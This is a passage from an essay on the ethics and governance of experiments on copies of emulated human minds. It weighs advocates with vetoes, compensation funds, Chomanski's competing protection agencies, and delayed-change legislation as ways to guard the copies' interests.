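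An advocate for the copies would also be human and, like everyone else, would gain from averting a catastrophe. Courts face a similar problem. A defence lawyer may be afraid of her client but still defend him well, because her profession expects it and she could lose her licence if she didn't. The advocate would need the same kind of professional duty, along with secure funding and a fixed term, so that a government could not dismiss her for using her veto.

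If the experiment had an even chance of success, its expected benefit in the invented numbers would be 500,000 units against 100 units of harm, yet one lawyer could veto it. Supporters of the veto have to accept this or explain who could overrule her. Anyone with that power would probably stand to gain from the experiment, which would bring back the conflict of interest.

The drawback would be smaller if the advocate took instructions from the copies, as lawyers do from clients who can give them. She would check that each copy understood the experiment and could refuse safely, and she would not block a copy that still wanted to take part. Her veto would be absolute only when a copy could no longer say what it wanted. Researchers working with willing copies would have less reason to resent her.

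Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, proposes letting people sue on behalf of emulations that cannot give instructions, such as emulated cats or dogs, and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse without waiting for a government to appoint anyone. American law has long offered a similar incentive to people who sue over fraud against the federal government, who can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered. Chomanski admits that people who earn money from finding abused emulations would have a financial interest in the abuse taking place.

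### Paying the copies

Compensation could correct the arithmetic more directly than an advocate could. If the laboratory had to compensate the copies for the whole harm, it or its funders would bear the full 100 units, however little they cared about the copies. They would go ahead only if the expected benefit exceeded that, so the threshold would return to 1 in 10,000. A laboratory that claims its experiment is worth ten thousand times the harm should also be able to raise the money, and if nobody will pay, that is evidence about how sincerely people believe the claim.

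If only surviving copies could claim compensation, the laboratory could save money by erasing copies. English common law had the same defect until Parliament changed it in 1846. A careless railway owed damages to a passenger it injured but usually nothing to the family of one it killed. The laboratory should therefore pay into a fund before it starts any copy, and owe more for a copy it erases than for one it keeps running.

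Payment also has to be worth something to a copy, and the most useful kind would probably be running time in conditions the copy chose. Sandberg has proposed that emulated people should have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because it is in a sense their body. A copy that owned its hardware could not be switched off to save money. But payment is also supposed to make the laboratory careful, and if running a copy became cheap, even a long and pleasant life for it might cost the laboratory too little to do that.

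Somebody also has to decide how much the distress was worth. The copies would have reason to name a high figure and the laboratory a low one, and nobody has experience setting such a price. A more serious problem is that paying somebody after hurting them does not replace asking first. Most people would not accept that a stranger had the right to break their arm if he paid the hospital bill and something extra. A copy that accepted the month for an agreed payment, and could have safely refused, would be in a much better position than one that received a larger sum afterwards without being asked.

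### Competing protectors

These remedies all rely on some authority to appoint the advocate or collect the money. Chomanski doubts that any single authority would do this well. He starts from the vulnerability of emulations. Following the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, he treats someone as vulnerable when they need something that only one other person can supply and that person is free to withhold it. An emulation needs its hardware and software to exist, so it is more vulnerable than nearly any human adult.

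He argues that whether it is acceptable to create such a being depends on what others are likely to do with their power over it. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on condition that a man called Balthasar controls a device in the child's brain that can change its personality or kill it. If everyone always acted justly, Balthasar could accept. In a world of sadists he should refuse, and no regulator could help because the regulators would be sadists too. The real world is somewhere between the two. A regulator may be better than the laboratory, but it also employs people who are sometimes selfish or badly informed.

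Chomanski finds little encouragement in existing institutions that protect vulnerable people. Licences for making emulations could go to whoever had political influence. Several studies have found that child protection investigations did not improve children's wellbeing, and researchers lack good ways to measure whether ethics boards protect research subjects. He also doubts that voters would correct a bad regulator, because most of them know little about policy and might not care enough about emulations to learn.

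Chomanski's alternative is to have agencies and countries compete to protect emulations. Emulations that could earn money would pay agencies for protection, and could switch if they were unhappy. Each agency would have a reason to look for badly protected emulations among its rivals' customers, since it might win them over. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. Chomanski describes these ideas as schematic, and offers them as an additional option rather than the only acceptable one.

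Protection agencies suit a settled population of working emulations better than they suit the test request. The 1,000 copies would have no income, would exist for only a month, and could not hire an agency unless the laboratory let one in. A footnote in Chomanski's paper suggests a partial solution. If an emulation were the same person as the original, the original could arrange its protection before the scan. Even if the copies were different people, the original could refuse to be scanned until the laboratory had signed a contract with an agency the original chose. The contract could give the agency access to the records and the right to stop the experiment.

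Competition among reviewers helps the copies only if the copies, or someone acting for them, choose the reviewer. When the laboratory chooses, it has a reason to pick whoever asks the fewest questions. The company behind PolyHeme withdrew its application from a board that had doubts and looked for other cities. Agencies paid by laboratories to certify their treatment of copies would lose business if they refused too often.

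Even a good agency would need somebody to enforce its contracts. If a laboratory locked the agency out and continued the edits, the agency would have to sue in the courts of a government whose citizens gained from the experiment. A copy's right to leave for another country would also need enforcing, because the laboratory could refuse to send it. Chomanski's agencies could make abuse more expensive and harder to hide, but they would still depend on the kind of central power he hoped to do without.

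### Deciding before anyone has a request

Deciding early can also reduce the conflict of interest. Bradley and Saad observe that people have little incentive to discount the interests of emulations now, because useful ones are not about to arrive. People have more incentive to discount the interests of AI systems that companies already sell or expect to sell within a few years. Legislators who wrote rules for emulations today would still gain from a safer future, but no laboratory would be asking them for a particular approval, and no president would be telling them that time was running out.

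Early rules are not necessarily fair. The American states that have denied legal personhood to AI acted long before any human emulation existed, and they did not have emulations in mind. Legislators with nothing at stake may pay little attention. A later legislature could also repeal the rules as soon as they became inconvenient, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution addresses a similar temptation by delaying any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members cannot vote themselves an immediate raise. A law for copies could use a similar delay. The legislature could tighten the rules at once, but any change that made it easier to harm copies would wait two years, so no laboratory with an urgent request could benefit from it. If a catastrophe threatened during those two years, the stricter rules would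 still apply, and legislators would have to accept that risk when they adopted the delay.
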